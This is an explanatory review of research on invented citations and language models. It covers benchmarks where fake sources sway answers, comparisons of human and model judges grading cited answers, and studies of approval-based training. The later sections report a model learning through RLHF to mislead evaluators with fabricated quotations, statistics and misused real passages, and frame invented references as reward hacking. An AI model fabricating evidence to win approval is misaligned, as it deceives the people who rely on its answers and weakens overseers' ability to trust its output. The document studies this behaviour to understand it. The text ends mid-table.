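Nearly all experiments on models so far attached the misleading source to a wrong answer, so they can't show how an invented citation affects a right one. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested both cases with AuthorityBench, a benchmark of 220,564 prompts that attach real and invented citations to true and false claims. An invented citation on a true claim raised errors in all seven models they tested.

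A different benchmark, also called *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), tests whether models can rank websites, films, songs and basketball players by standing. It uses no invented citations.

### The four combinations

Khurana and colleagues took 110,282 claims from four existing collections: 30,000 each from law and medicine, 27,358 from school science and 22,924 from general knowledge. The general knowledge claims are short statements that an earlier team had labeled true or false using Wikipedia. The rest come from multiple-choice questions, and each states either the right answer or a wrong one. For example, the science collection asks what water falling from the sky is called, so a claim with the answer "precipitation" is true and one with "erosion" is false.

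The researchers paired the claims with real and invented citations, each made up of an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. This gives four cells of about 55,000 prompts:

| | Real citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Precipitation, with the details of a published paper. Extra errors here mean that a citation can disturb a right answer even when the source exists. | Precipitation, with a paper that nobody wrote. Extra errors here suggest that the fake source discredits the claim. |
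| False claim | Erosion, with the details of a published paper. Extra errors mean that a genuine source lends the mistake credibility. | Erosion, with a paper that nobody wrote. This is the usual worry about fake references. |

The models also received every claim without a citation. A model unaffected by citations would make the same errors on all three versions of a claim.

Most of the "real" citations are probably irrelevant to the claims they accompany. The science and medical ones come from separate collections of research papers, and the researchers don't describe matching papers to claims. Half of all the citations come from a different field than the claim. There were no scholarly citations for general knowledge claims, so the researchers filled in authors, venues and years from the other three fields. The design has no condition that pairs a true claim with a source that supports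 it. A model also couldn't easily tell real citations from invented ones, because it saw no titles.

### More errors on true claims

Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, labeled each answer as hallucinated or not. Three models answered all the prompts, and the other four answered a balanced subset of 15,000. The error rates below leave out refusals, which were under 2%:

| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, invented citation | Change (points) | False claims, no citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
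|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | +22.3 | 39.9% | Fewer errors (−13.9) |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | +19.6 | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | +15.0 | 17.0% | Fewer errors (−6.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | +10.2 | 11.2% | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | +3.8 | 21.5% | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | +3.7 | 42.2% | More errors |
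| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | +3.2 | 19.4% | Almost none |

For three models, the changes differ slightly from the gap between the columns, probably because the paper mixes figures from the subset and the full set.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 points (DeepSeek) to 15.6 points (GPT 5.4 mini). So for GPT, only about 4 of the 19.6 points depended on the citation being invented.

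Khurana and colleagues write that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but their figures contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B got 24.1% of these claims wrong, compared with 42.2% of false claims without a citation. DeepSeek got 16.3% and 19.4% wrong. They also conclude that more capable models are no safer. This is true among the seven models they tested, but all seven are small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 might behave differently.

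### Scrutiny or endorsement

The researchers offer two possible explanations for why citations help some models catch false claims but lead others to accept more of them. A citation may prompt Llama, Claude and GPT to examine the claim more closely, while the Gemma models and Phi-4 may treat it as an endorsement. The researchers think this difference is a property of model families, though Gemma is the only family with two models in the test.

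The results on true claims can test both readings, because a model that doubts more claims should wrongly reject more true ones, and a model that believes more claims should wrongly reject fewer:

| If the citation makes a model... | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims | Models with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt the claim more | Rise | Fall | Llama, Claude, GPT |
| Believe the claim more | Fall | Rise | None |
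| Do something else | Rise | Rise | Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Phi-4 |

So endorsement can't fully explain the results for the Gemma models and Phi-4. Perhaps the citations sometimes misled them and sometimes put them off. The models may also have invented details about the source, which the judge could count as an error whether or not the claim was true.

Greater scrutiny better explains the other three models' results, but it didn't make them more accurate. If every error was a wrong verdict on the claim, Claude rejected 32% of the true claims and 83% of the false ones without a citation, a gap of 51 points. With an invented citation, it rejected 47% and about 90%, a gap of 42 points. Llama's gap shrank from 39 points to 30. Both models rejected more true and false claims when given an invented citation, but the increase was larger for true claims.

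In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) also found indiscriminate suspicion. When they asked six models for a statistical review of one claim at a time, all six criticized every claim, including the valid ones.

### What the error label counts

When a true claim comes with an invented citation, a model might reply in at least three ways. It might say that the claim is false. It might say that the claim is right but that it can't find the paper, which is the best reply available. Or it might accept the claim and describe what the nonexistent paper found. The judge gives each answer a single yes-or-no label, so the results can't distinguish these replies.

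The judge saw whether the claim was true, along with details of the source, but the paper doesn't print the judge's instructions. If the judge mainly compared the answer's verdict with the truth, a hedged answer such as "I can't confirm this" would count as an error on a true claim and as correct on a false one. That alone could produce the pattern in Llama, Claude and GPT. There is good evidence that a fake citation makes these models less likely to confirm a true claim, but it is less certain that it makes them call the claim false.

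The general knowledge results make me-too denial an unlikely explanation for all of the errors.

Such reflexive denial would have to include most of the simplest facts in the benchmark. With an invented citation, the error rate on true claims in this domain was 77.9% for Llama, 77.4% for Claude and 68.9% for GPT. Claude probably often declined to confirm that the cited source supported these short Wikipedia facts, rather than calling three quarters of them false.

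General knowledge also has a large influence on the overall results. Khurana and colleagues put the effect in this domain at 1.35 standard deviations for Claude, which implies an error rate of roughly 20% without a citation and an increase of more than 55 percentage points when one is added. The domain supplies about a fifth of the claims, so it would account for about 12 of Claude's 15 points. That leaves an average increase of around 4 points in law, medicine and science. By the same rough estimate, general knowledge accounts for about half of Llama's increase.

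General knowledge is also the domain with the filled-in citations, where a "real" citation gives the author, venue and year of a paper about something else, so comparing real and invented citations means little. A careful reader would also be puzzled to see a medical journal cited for a pop group's founding date. But a mismatch of fields can't be the reason for Claude, because citations from the claim's own field and from other fields affected it almost equally. Perhaps any scholarly citation looks odd next to trivia.

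The choice of judge raises another doubt. The researchers chose Qwen3-8B for its score on a Vectara leaderboard that measures how often a model adds unsupported statements when it summarizes an article. Writing a faithful summary is a different skill from labeling other models' answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B as a judge and found that references sometimes swayed it.

A judge that makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere only blurs the results. One that makes more mistakes when a citation is present can create an effect from nothing. If the judge wrongly flags a share *a* of good answers and misses a share *b* of bad ones, then

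measured error rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true error rate

Suppose that the true rate of bad answers is 15% with or without a citation, and that the judge misses 10% of them. If citations raise its false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%, the measured rate rises from 17.8% to 21.2%. This 3.4-point increase is as large as the whole effect in DeepSeek, Gemma 3 or Phi-4. An increase of 15 points would require a false-alarm rate of about 23%, which is too high for random slips but possible if the judge treats doubt about a citation as an error.

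Two researchers checked 1,500 of the outputs by hand. The paper reports 90.7% agreement and a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.83. Two people giving yes-or-no labels with 90.7% agreement can't have a kappa above about 0.82, so the two figures probably describe different comparisons. One may be the judge's agreement with the researchers, but the paper doesn't specify this. Khurana and colleagues have released their data and code, so someone could relabel the answers and record separately whether each one accepts the claim and whether it accepts the source.

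### Journals, fields and wording

The invented citations named venues from four tiers of prestige. The tier made no consistent difference in any model, and error rates varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. The region suggested by an author's surname didn't matter either.

These comparisons seem to combine true and false claims. If a prestigious journal made a model accept more claims of both kinds, the model would make more errors on the false ones and fewer on the true ones, and the average might barely change. Models can rank sources by prominence to some extent. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B ranked web domains in an order that correlated at up to 0.67 with how prominently other sites link to them. Those tests covered websites rather than journals, but the flat results in Khurana's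 study don't rule out that the same model can tell a famous journal from an obscure one.

Legal claims had the smallest increases in error rate, many of them not significant. The researchers attribute this to the distinctive style of legal writing and the low initial error rates. The resistance depended on the citations also coming from law. DeepSeek got 7.0% of legal claims wrong with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields.

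The wording of a citation mattered more than the prestige of its source. Opening with "According to" and the source was the most or second most harmful format for five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year was the least harmful format for six of them, and it sometimes led to fewer errors than giving no citation.

### FalseCite and its false claims

The closest predecessor, FalseCite, covers only false claims. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) took about 82,000 of them from the same general knowledge and science collections. They attributed each claim to a well-known institution, such as the World Health Organization or the *Wall Street Journal*, with phrases like "Experts at" or "According to". They chose the institution at random or by how closely it matched the topic, and GPT-4.1 labeled the answers.

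| Model | No citation | Random source | Matching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% wrong | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model without citations, and it lost the most accuracy when they were added. When told that Darth Vader's creator was a Canadian filmmaker, it replied that George Lucas is American. When the prompt credited the claim to Associated Press analysts, it wrote about "Canadian filmmaker George Lucas". Mao and colleagues suggest that believable citations work better on stronger models, but random sources lowered even GPT-4o-mini's accuracy slightly more than believable ones did.

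FalseCite's labels are unreliable too. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored 75.2% on a benchmark for spotting hallucinations, and the researchers told it to assess the claim and not the citation. Yet they treated similar answers differently in their published examples. They accepted Falcon's answer that, according to the World Health Organization, Led Zeppelin was a rock band. But they presented an answer from GPT-4o-mini as a hallucination. That answer correctly explained that water from the sky is precipitation, but it also discussed nonexistent WHO data about it.

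The large increase that FalseCite found for GPT-4o-mini seems to conflict with the fall in errors that Khurana and colleagues found for GPT 5.4 mini on false claims. The newer model may be more skeptical. The wording probably also contributes, since every FalseCite prompt puts the source before the claim, the position that did the most harm in AuthorityBench. Nobody has run one model on both benchmarks.

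### An older finding that references hardly matter

In 2024, references appeared to have no effect on models' judgments. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing each side. A model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and answered using only those texts. Each paragraph faced at least five opponents, in both orders. Its win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported.

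The researchers then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs. One edit added references to scientific sources without changing the content, and others made the text more technical, confident or objective. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the stylistic edits had no effect or a negative one. Adding a line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

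The models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, are long out of date. *MillStone* (2025) also criticizes the prompts because they may strongly bias the answers. Even so, the result conflicts with the later ones less than it seems to.

In Wan and colleagues' test, a reference was a small addition to a paragraph of about 365 words, and the two paragraphs differed in many other ways. Schuster and colleagues used tables that gave a model only the source to choose by, so the source could easily determine its choice. A prompt in AuthorityBench is usually a single sentence, so the citation makes up a large part of it. The model may already know about the subject and is free to doubt the citation, whereas Wan and colleagues told their models to use only the texts, which discourages doubt.

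The details given with a citation also affect how much it persuades models. Pradhan and Goley showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. When one source disagreed with the other three, adding a plausible description of its method moved the models most of the way to its estimate. Valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect, and technical jargon from the wrong field had almost none of it. Wan's edits added references but no new evidence, whereas an impossible statistic looks like new evidence to a model that doesn't check it.

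When the models were told to review the claim on its own, they identified an impossibly narrow confidence interval at least 95% of the time. When they had four sources to combine, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned that interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often relied on the source anyway. In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with an interval 0.06 points wide, while the other sources put it at around 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%.

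## People and model judges grading the same cited answers

The studies so far mostly gave people and model judges different answers to grade, so any difference between their judgments could come from the answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* compares people and model judges on the same pairs of answers. The researchers took existing human votes, had four model judges vote on the same pairs, and estimated how much citations mattered to each grader.

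### Two sets of votes and four judges

The researchers needed answers with citations, at least two answers per question and a clear human preference, and only two public datasets qualified. They took 12,249 comparisons between 23 models from SciArena, leaving out ties and any pair in which an answer had no citations. The other dataset, *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), draws about 21,400 questions from survey articles in 75 research fields. For that dataset, 31 paid experts, nearly all PhD students, compared answers written by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 169 of these comparisons were usable.

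SciArena's answers cite papers by author and year in the text, as in "Wei et al. 2023a", while ResearchQA's use bracketed numbers and a reference list at the end.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, four models that anyone can download. Only Skywork-Critic was trained specifically to grade. The prompt told each judge to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations, and to reply with a single letter. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. Asking the judges to reason before choosing left 84% to 95% of their choices on SciArena unchanged.

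In earlier tests, model judges often disagreed with people about cited answers. Zhao and colleagues had models judge 2,000 pairs of answers from SciArena. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the human voter 65.1% of the time, compared with 82% for a second human expert. On ResearchQA, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the experts 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 84% of the time. Different preferences about citations could be part of the reason.

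### Separating citations from everything else

Suppose one model writes excellent answers and also cites many different papers. A simple comparison would give the citations credit for the writing. The researchers dealt with this by using a mixed-effects model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry method that Miroyan and colleagues used. In simplified form, for answers A and B,

log odds that A wins = adjustments for groups + sum of (effect of a feature × A's lead in that feature)

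The group adjustments, called random effects, allow for some models being better than others, overall or on certain kinds of question. The method assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve centered on zero, which stops a model with few votes from getting an extreme estimate. The effects of the features, called fixed effects, apply to all comparisons, though the SciArena version lets them vary somewhat between pairs of models, subjects and types of question. The researchers checked the adjustments by using them to rank the 23 models, and the order closely matched SciArena's own ranking (a correlation of 0.92).

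They then converted each effect into percentage points of win rate for a typical lead (one standard deviation). An effect of 1.8 points means the answer with the typical lead wins 51.8% of the time if the two answers are otherwise equal.

One feature is the number of citations. Another is citation diversity, which depends on how evenly an answer spreads its citations over its sources:

diversity = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

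Here *p* is the share of the answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all its sources. An answer that cites three papers twice each gives each paper a third of its citations, so its diversity is −3 × ⅓ × log₂ ⅓, or about 1.58. Four made-up answers show how diversity and number can come apart:

| Answer | Citations | How it spreads them | Diversity | Equivalent number of equally cited sources |
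|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | Six papers once each | 2.58 | 6 |
| Q | 6 | Three papers twice each | 1.58 | 3 |
| R | 3 | Three papers once each | 1.58 | 3 |
| S | 6 | One paper four times, two papers once each | 1.25 | 2.4 |

The researchers also included each answer's length and the share of its content that the other answer lacked, which they estimated with a small language model. For SciArena they added the average age of the cited papers. For ResearchQA they added citation mismatches, meaning numbers in the text with no entry in the reference list or entries that the text never cites.

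### What people and judges favored on SciArena

These are the changes in win rate, in percentage points, for a typical lead in each feature. Those marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Grader | More diverse citations | More citations | Older citations | Longer answer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | +0.7 (n.s.) | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +10.1 | +11.3 |
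| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | −0.5 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | −0.6 (n.s.) | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

People and model judges both favored diverse citations, but the judges' preference was about three to four times as strong. The human preference is only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points. The analysis doesn't adjust for individual voters, so if some researchers consistently like varied sources and others don't care, the true interval is wider and may include zero. The evidence that people disliked extra citations is stronger.

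Inconsistent voting would weaken any human preference, but it can't explain a gap this large. If two experts agree 82% of the time and each occasionally departs at random from a shared verdict, each departs on about 10% of votes. This would shrink every effect by a fifth. Without that inconsistency, the human diversity effect would be about 2.2 points, still well below the model judges' 5.2 to 7.5.

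Differences in the instructions may explain more of the gap. The model judges were told to consider the use of citations, while people on SciArena are asked to choose the answer that best meets their need for information. The human figure also averages over many people, whose preferences can cancel out, whereas a single judge applies the same preferences 12,249 times.

Unique content still had a larger effect than citation diversity on all four judges, and a typical lead in unique content moved Qwen by 18 points. The researchers think this is natural, because citations make up only a small part of an answer's text and the judges couldn't look anything up.

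The judges differed most in how they responded to the number of citations. Skywork would pick an answer with a typical lead in citations in only about 37% of comparisons, while Gemma would pick it in about 51%. Skywork was also the only judge that didn't favor longer answers. The researchers warn against choosing a judge solely by how often it agrees with people, since two judges with similar agreement rates can have quite different biases.

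### Why extra citations counted against an answer

The negative effect of extra citations seems to contradict Search Arena, where voters favored answers with more cited sources, and SciArena's original analysis, which found a slight advantage of about one point. Most of this conflict is explained by what the new analysis holds fixed.

The effect of citation count applies to answers with equal diversity, such as Q and R in the table of made-up answers. Q has three more citations than R, all to papers it already cites. The −3.5 points therefore mostly measure a dislike of repeated citations, which can clutter the text without giving the reader new sources. Miroyan and colleagues didn't hold diversity fixed, so their positive effect includes the benefit of citing additional sources.

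An answer that cites more papers, as P does compared with R, gains points for diversity and loses points for citation count. The net effect depends on the size of a typical lead, which the paper doesn't report. If a typical lead were 1 unit of diversity and 6 citations, P would gain 1.8 points over R for diversity and lose the same amount for count. That would fit the near-zero effect in the original SciArena analysis, which used the total number of citations without separating new sources from repeated ones.

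The researchers also left out every pair in which one answer had no citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the first link raised trust and four more added almost nothing. If citations affect votes the same way, the new analysis is missing the comparisons in which they would help most. It covers only choices between two cited answers, so it can't show whether having any citations helps.

The two sites also differ in their voters and in how answers get their sources, so some real disagreement between the public and researchers may remain. The SciArena analysis can't show how Search Arena's voters would react to repeated citations. Testing that would require adding citation diversity to Miroyan and colleagues' regression, which their published data would allow.

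### References that do not match the text

On ResearchQA, people again preferred diverse citations and fewer of them:

| Grader | More diverse citations | More citations | More mismatches | Longer answer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +11.7 | −6.5 | −10.1 | +21.4 | −0.2 (n.s.) |
| Llama | +7.8 | +0.7 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) | +9.1 | +1.1 (n.s.) |
| Gemma | +8.8 | +1.5 (n.s.) | −2.3 (n.s.) | +11.2 | +2.8 (n.s.) |
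| Qwen | +4.4 (n.s.) | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.4 (n.s.) | +5.9 | +7.2 |
| Skywork | +0.3 (n.s.) | −2.3 (n.s.) | +1.2 (n.s.) | +2.0 (n.s.) | +0.7 (n.s.) |

On ResearchQA, people cared more about diversity than any of the judges did, so the judges' stronger preference for it on SciArena isn't a general rule. Length mattered far more to people than it had on SciArena, perhaps because the ResearchQA experts also scored each answer against a checklist of points, and longer answers tend to cover more of them.

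People and model judges differed most clearly in how they responded to mismatches, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh reference in the list. A typical excess of mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points when people voted, but had no significant effect on any model judge. The researchers regard the human reaction as sensible, since a mismatch can be a sign of an invented citation. The judges could have spotted these errors too, because doing so doesn't require opening a source.

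The size of the human penalty is uncertain because there were only 169 comparisons and only a minority of answers had mismatches. Its confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 17.0 points. Gemma's interval runs from a penalty of 6.0 points to a bonus of 1.3, so Gemma may penalize mismatches nearly as much as people do. The gap between people and the other three model judges is more convincing. The model judges' intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the analysis treats a judge's verdicts on the two orders of a pair as independent.

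The ResearchQA estimates also don't adjust for which model wrote each answer, though all the answers come from the same two models. If one model made more mismatches and also wrote answers that the experts disliked for other reasons, some of that dislike would show up as a penalty for mismatches. The large effect of length might arise in a similar way. Adjusting for the model would be easy, but with so few comparisons it might leave little to measure.

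### Opening the sources

In both datasets, people could open the cited sources but the model judges couldn't. This is the main obstacle to treating the results as a contrast between human and machine judgment, because the two groups might choose more alike if people saw only the text or if the judges could read the papers.

Access to sources could matter even for errors that are visible in the text. If reference 7 has no entry, a person who wants to follow it can't, but a model judge that can't open any source is unaffected. Access could also account for some of the difference on SciArena. A researcher who opens a paper, or already knows it, can decide whether it's worth citing. A judge that sees only "Wei et al. 2023a" has little to go on except the number and variety of such labels, which might make it rely more on diversity.

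But access may matter less than this suggests, because people rarely open sources. Access also can't explain why the effect of extra citations ranged from −12.8 to +1.4 points across the four judges, since they all had the same text.

A fairer comparison would have people vote on the same pairs with the links removed. Giving the judges the cited documents would test the other half of the explanation, and the researchers recommend doing this whenever model judges label preference data. They also suggest written criteria for judging citations, for both people and models, because even experts may rely on rules of thumb.

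### Damaged reference lists

The comparisons so far are correlations, as the researchers stress, because nobody changed the citations in the answers. For the judges, they also ran an experiment. They picked one answer at random from each ResearchQA pair and damaged its reference list, leaving the text and its numbered citations alone. Then they measured how much less often the judge chose that answer than it had before the damage:

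| Damage to the reference list | Drop in preference (points) | Significant for |
|---|---|---|
| Each year replaced with a future one | 5.9 to 20.1 for all three kinds of damage | All four judges |
| Each year replaced with a random wrong past one | 2.7 to 9.2 more than for future years | All four judges |
| Words of each title shuffled | Within the same 5.9 to 20.1 | All four judges |
| Web addresses swapped between references | 2.0 to 4.0 | Gemma and Skywork |

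When a judge had chosen the selected answer in both orders, shuffled titles made it switch in at least one order for 36% to 46% of pairs, and wrong past years did so for 37% to 67%. These shares are larger than the drops in preference because they leave out pairs in which the answer had already lost in at least one order, and because a switch in one order counts as only half a pair. For example, if a judge had favored the selected answer in both orders in 70 of the 169 pairs and switched once in half of them, the answer would lose 35 of 338 judgments, or about 10 points.

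So the judges did take reference lists into account, and errors in them could decide a choice. But the results don't show that the judges recognized the references as invalid, because three of the four kinds of damage can also make a list look strange. When a title's words are in random order, for example, no reader can tell what the source is about. A judge can reasonably mark the answer down for that without knowing whether the paper exists.

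The results for years are more puzzling, because judges penalized future dates less than wrong past dates, even though a future date is obviously wrong. A model judge may not recognize a future date, since it doesn't have today's date unless someone supplies it, and this prompt didn't. A year slightly ahead may also look recent. A random past year can clash with the title, for instance by placing a paper on chatbots in the 1980s, and can make the sources look out of date.

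The judges on SciArena showed no significant preference for newer papers. However, about four in five citations there date from after 2019, so this is weak evidence of how a judge would treat a list of papers from the 1970s.

The judges may also have remembered when some of the papers came out. That would be a real check, but it works only for papers that a model remembers from its training. Comparing famous papers with obscure ones would help distinguish memory from a general sense that a date looks wrong. Changing years by only one or two would also help, since a small error is hard to spot without knowing the paper.

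The original years may not have been reliable either. In one example published with ResearchQA, the reference list dates DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, to 1910, apparently because the system that wrote the answer mistook a code for October 2019 for a year. That system was not one of the two in the experiment, but if their reference lists contain similar errors, the judges were sometimes comparing two wrong dates.

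Swapping the web addresses had the smallest effect. It is the damage most like an irrelevant citation, because each link still leads to a real page, but not the one its title describes. An address may contain words from the title that reveal the swap, but many addresses of research papers are only strings of numbers, so a judge would have to open the link to notice. When Ye and colleagues added invented references, judges also reacted least to web addresses. Only 126 pairs had enough references to swap, so the effect could be somewhat larger or smaller than measured.

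The pattern is better explained by judges reacting to how a reference looks than by judges being able to tell whether it is valid, though the researchers leave the question open. They didn't run the most direct test, which would have been to replace a real reference with a tidy, believable one to a paper that doesn't exist. They also didn't include harmless edits, such as changing a preprint's date to the year of its journal version, to see how much any change to the list affects the grade. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, well-presented fabrications drew judges towards wrong answers, which suggests what the missing test might show. People haven't graded the damaged lists, so it's unknown whether researchers would have noticed a wrong year or a swapped link more often than the judges did.

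## Training on approval and the growth of invented references

A reward model that has learned from graders to score answers with references higher can pass that preference on to the models trained with it. When the graders are people, this kind of post-training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The danger is reward hacking, where scores rise but the answers don't improve.

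### More approval for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. A small Llama 2 model answered reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it further with one of two reward models, the first trained on people's ratings of such arguments and the second on Chatbot Arena votes.

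The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the model's answers from before and after this training. The evaluators saw the passage, both options and the model's argument. They had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

| Reward model learned from | Wrong-answer acceptance before | After | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
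|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, but the model was right about as often as before. With the first reward model, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so they had not become lazier, but at an ordinary reading speed that is enough for only about a fifth of the passage.

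For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting model on whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy improved, and the rate at which evaluators accepted its wrong answers rose much less. Its arguments were often unconvincing, because this training didn't reward convincing ones, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

### Quotations that evaluators believed

The model invented evidence both before and after training on approval. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and evaluators noticed. After training, they were more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model argued for the wrong option with quoted passages full of researchers' names, dates and dollar amounts, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated. One evaluator agreed with the model's answer because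 of the "statement and statistics".

The trained model also became better at misusing real text. Asked about a story in which the Belphins are robots, it argued that they were an alien race and quoted lines that seemed to fit. An evaluator wrote that the argument provided the evidence needed. Looking up such a quotation doesn't expose the error unless the evaluator also reads the text around it, just as checking that a source exists doesn't show whether it is relevant.

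This part of the study consists of examples. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted wrong answers contained invented or misused evidence, so it isn't clear how much of the 24-point rise came from such evidence. The trained model's arguments also contained fewer contradictions and obvious fallacies, which would persuade people even without quotations.

### A dispute over the experiment

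Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found two serious problems. The reward models never saw the story that the questions were about, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training saw only about the first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of a typical story. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from that excerpt. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could improve only by becoming more persuasive.

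When Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1, gave both models the whole story and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They then cut the stories short again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the reward rose, so the result didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. They tested only the Chatbot Arena reward model and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the original experiment greatly exaggerates the effect of standard training.

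Wen said the reward models weren't given the story because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. This is a weak general defense, since those judges had other help that the reward models lacked. But the setup is fairly realistic for references, because a language model without web search has to write them from memory, and a typical reward model scores them without opening any source. Wen's experiment shows what can happen in that situation, and the corrected version shows what can happen when both the writer and the grader have the source.

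### Questions with no true reference

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studies references to published work, which Wen and colleagues didn't. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analyses before asking a model any questions.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medicine, with 300 from each. A third concern well-known works, such as Supreme Court opinions or papers with thousands of citations. Another third concern real but obscure works cited fewer than 50 times. The rest ask for something that doesn't exist, so any reference given in answer must be invented. To make sure of this, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and discarded any question that came close to a real work.

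The design relied on the questions about obscure works. A model can rarely recall either an obscure work or a nonexistent one, so if it invents references only because it can't recall real ones, it should behave similarly on both kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted that if post-training rewards invention, invented references would increase most for obscure works, where a model has the strongest evidence that there is something to cite.

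The main experiment used twelve checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training, from three families that anyone can download: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, both built on Llama 3.1, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each family included a base model trained only to predict text, a version tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), a version then tuned on preferences between answers, and the final release.

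Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the bare question, another also asked for at least two academic citations, and a third asked for at least three substantive paragraphs without mentioning sources. The last said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 references. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it had at least one invented reference, so answers with no references counted as clean.

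### What happened when users asked for citations

Asking for citations raised the share of fabricated answers from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. These estimates weight each kind of question equally. The exact levels depend on an imperfect automated checker. The rise in post-trained models was smaller, from 31.7% to 57.2%, before Naboulsi had the checker re-examine references that a database search had accepted.

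The three base models mostly responded to the request by not citing anything, so their lower rate doesn't mean they were more careful. A base model continues a text instead of following instructions. But when Naboulsi later added Qwen2.5-72B, which its developers released as a base model, its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% under the same request, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. With three checkpoints added, the request barely changed the base models' average, while the post-trained models' average still rose from 35.2% to 74.9%.

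Longer answers have more room for references, but length accounts for roughly 11 of the 40 points of the rise, since the request for three paragraphs raised the share in post-trained models only to about 45%.

Much of the remaining 28 points may reflect the number of references, since an answer counts as fabricated if it contains even one invented reference. If each reference had a 50% chance of being invented, half of all answers with one reference would be fabricated, compared with three quarters of those with two. That 25-point difference is about the size of the gap between the two requests. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references, the difference between post-trained and base models in their response to the request shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. But the request itself changes the number of references, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate writing more references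 from being more likely to invent them.

These are the observed shares of fabricated answers for each kind of question, with base and post-trained models combined:

| The question concerns | Bare question | Two citations requested | Longer answer requested | Told that uncertainty is fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
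| A work that doesn't exist | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

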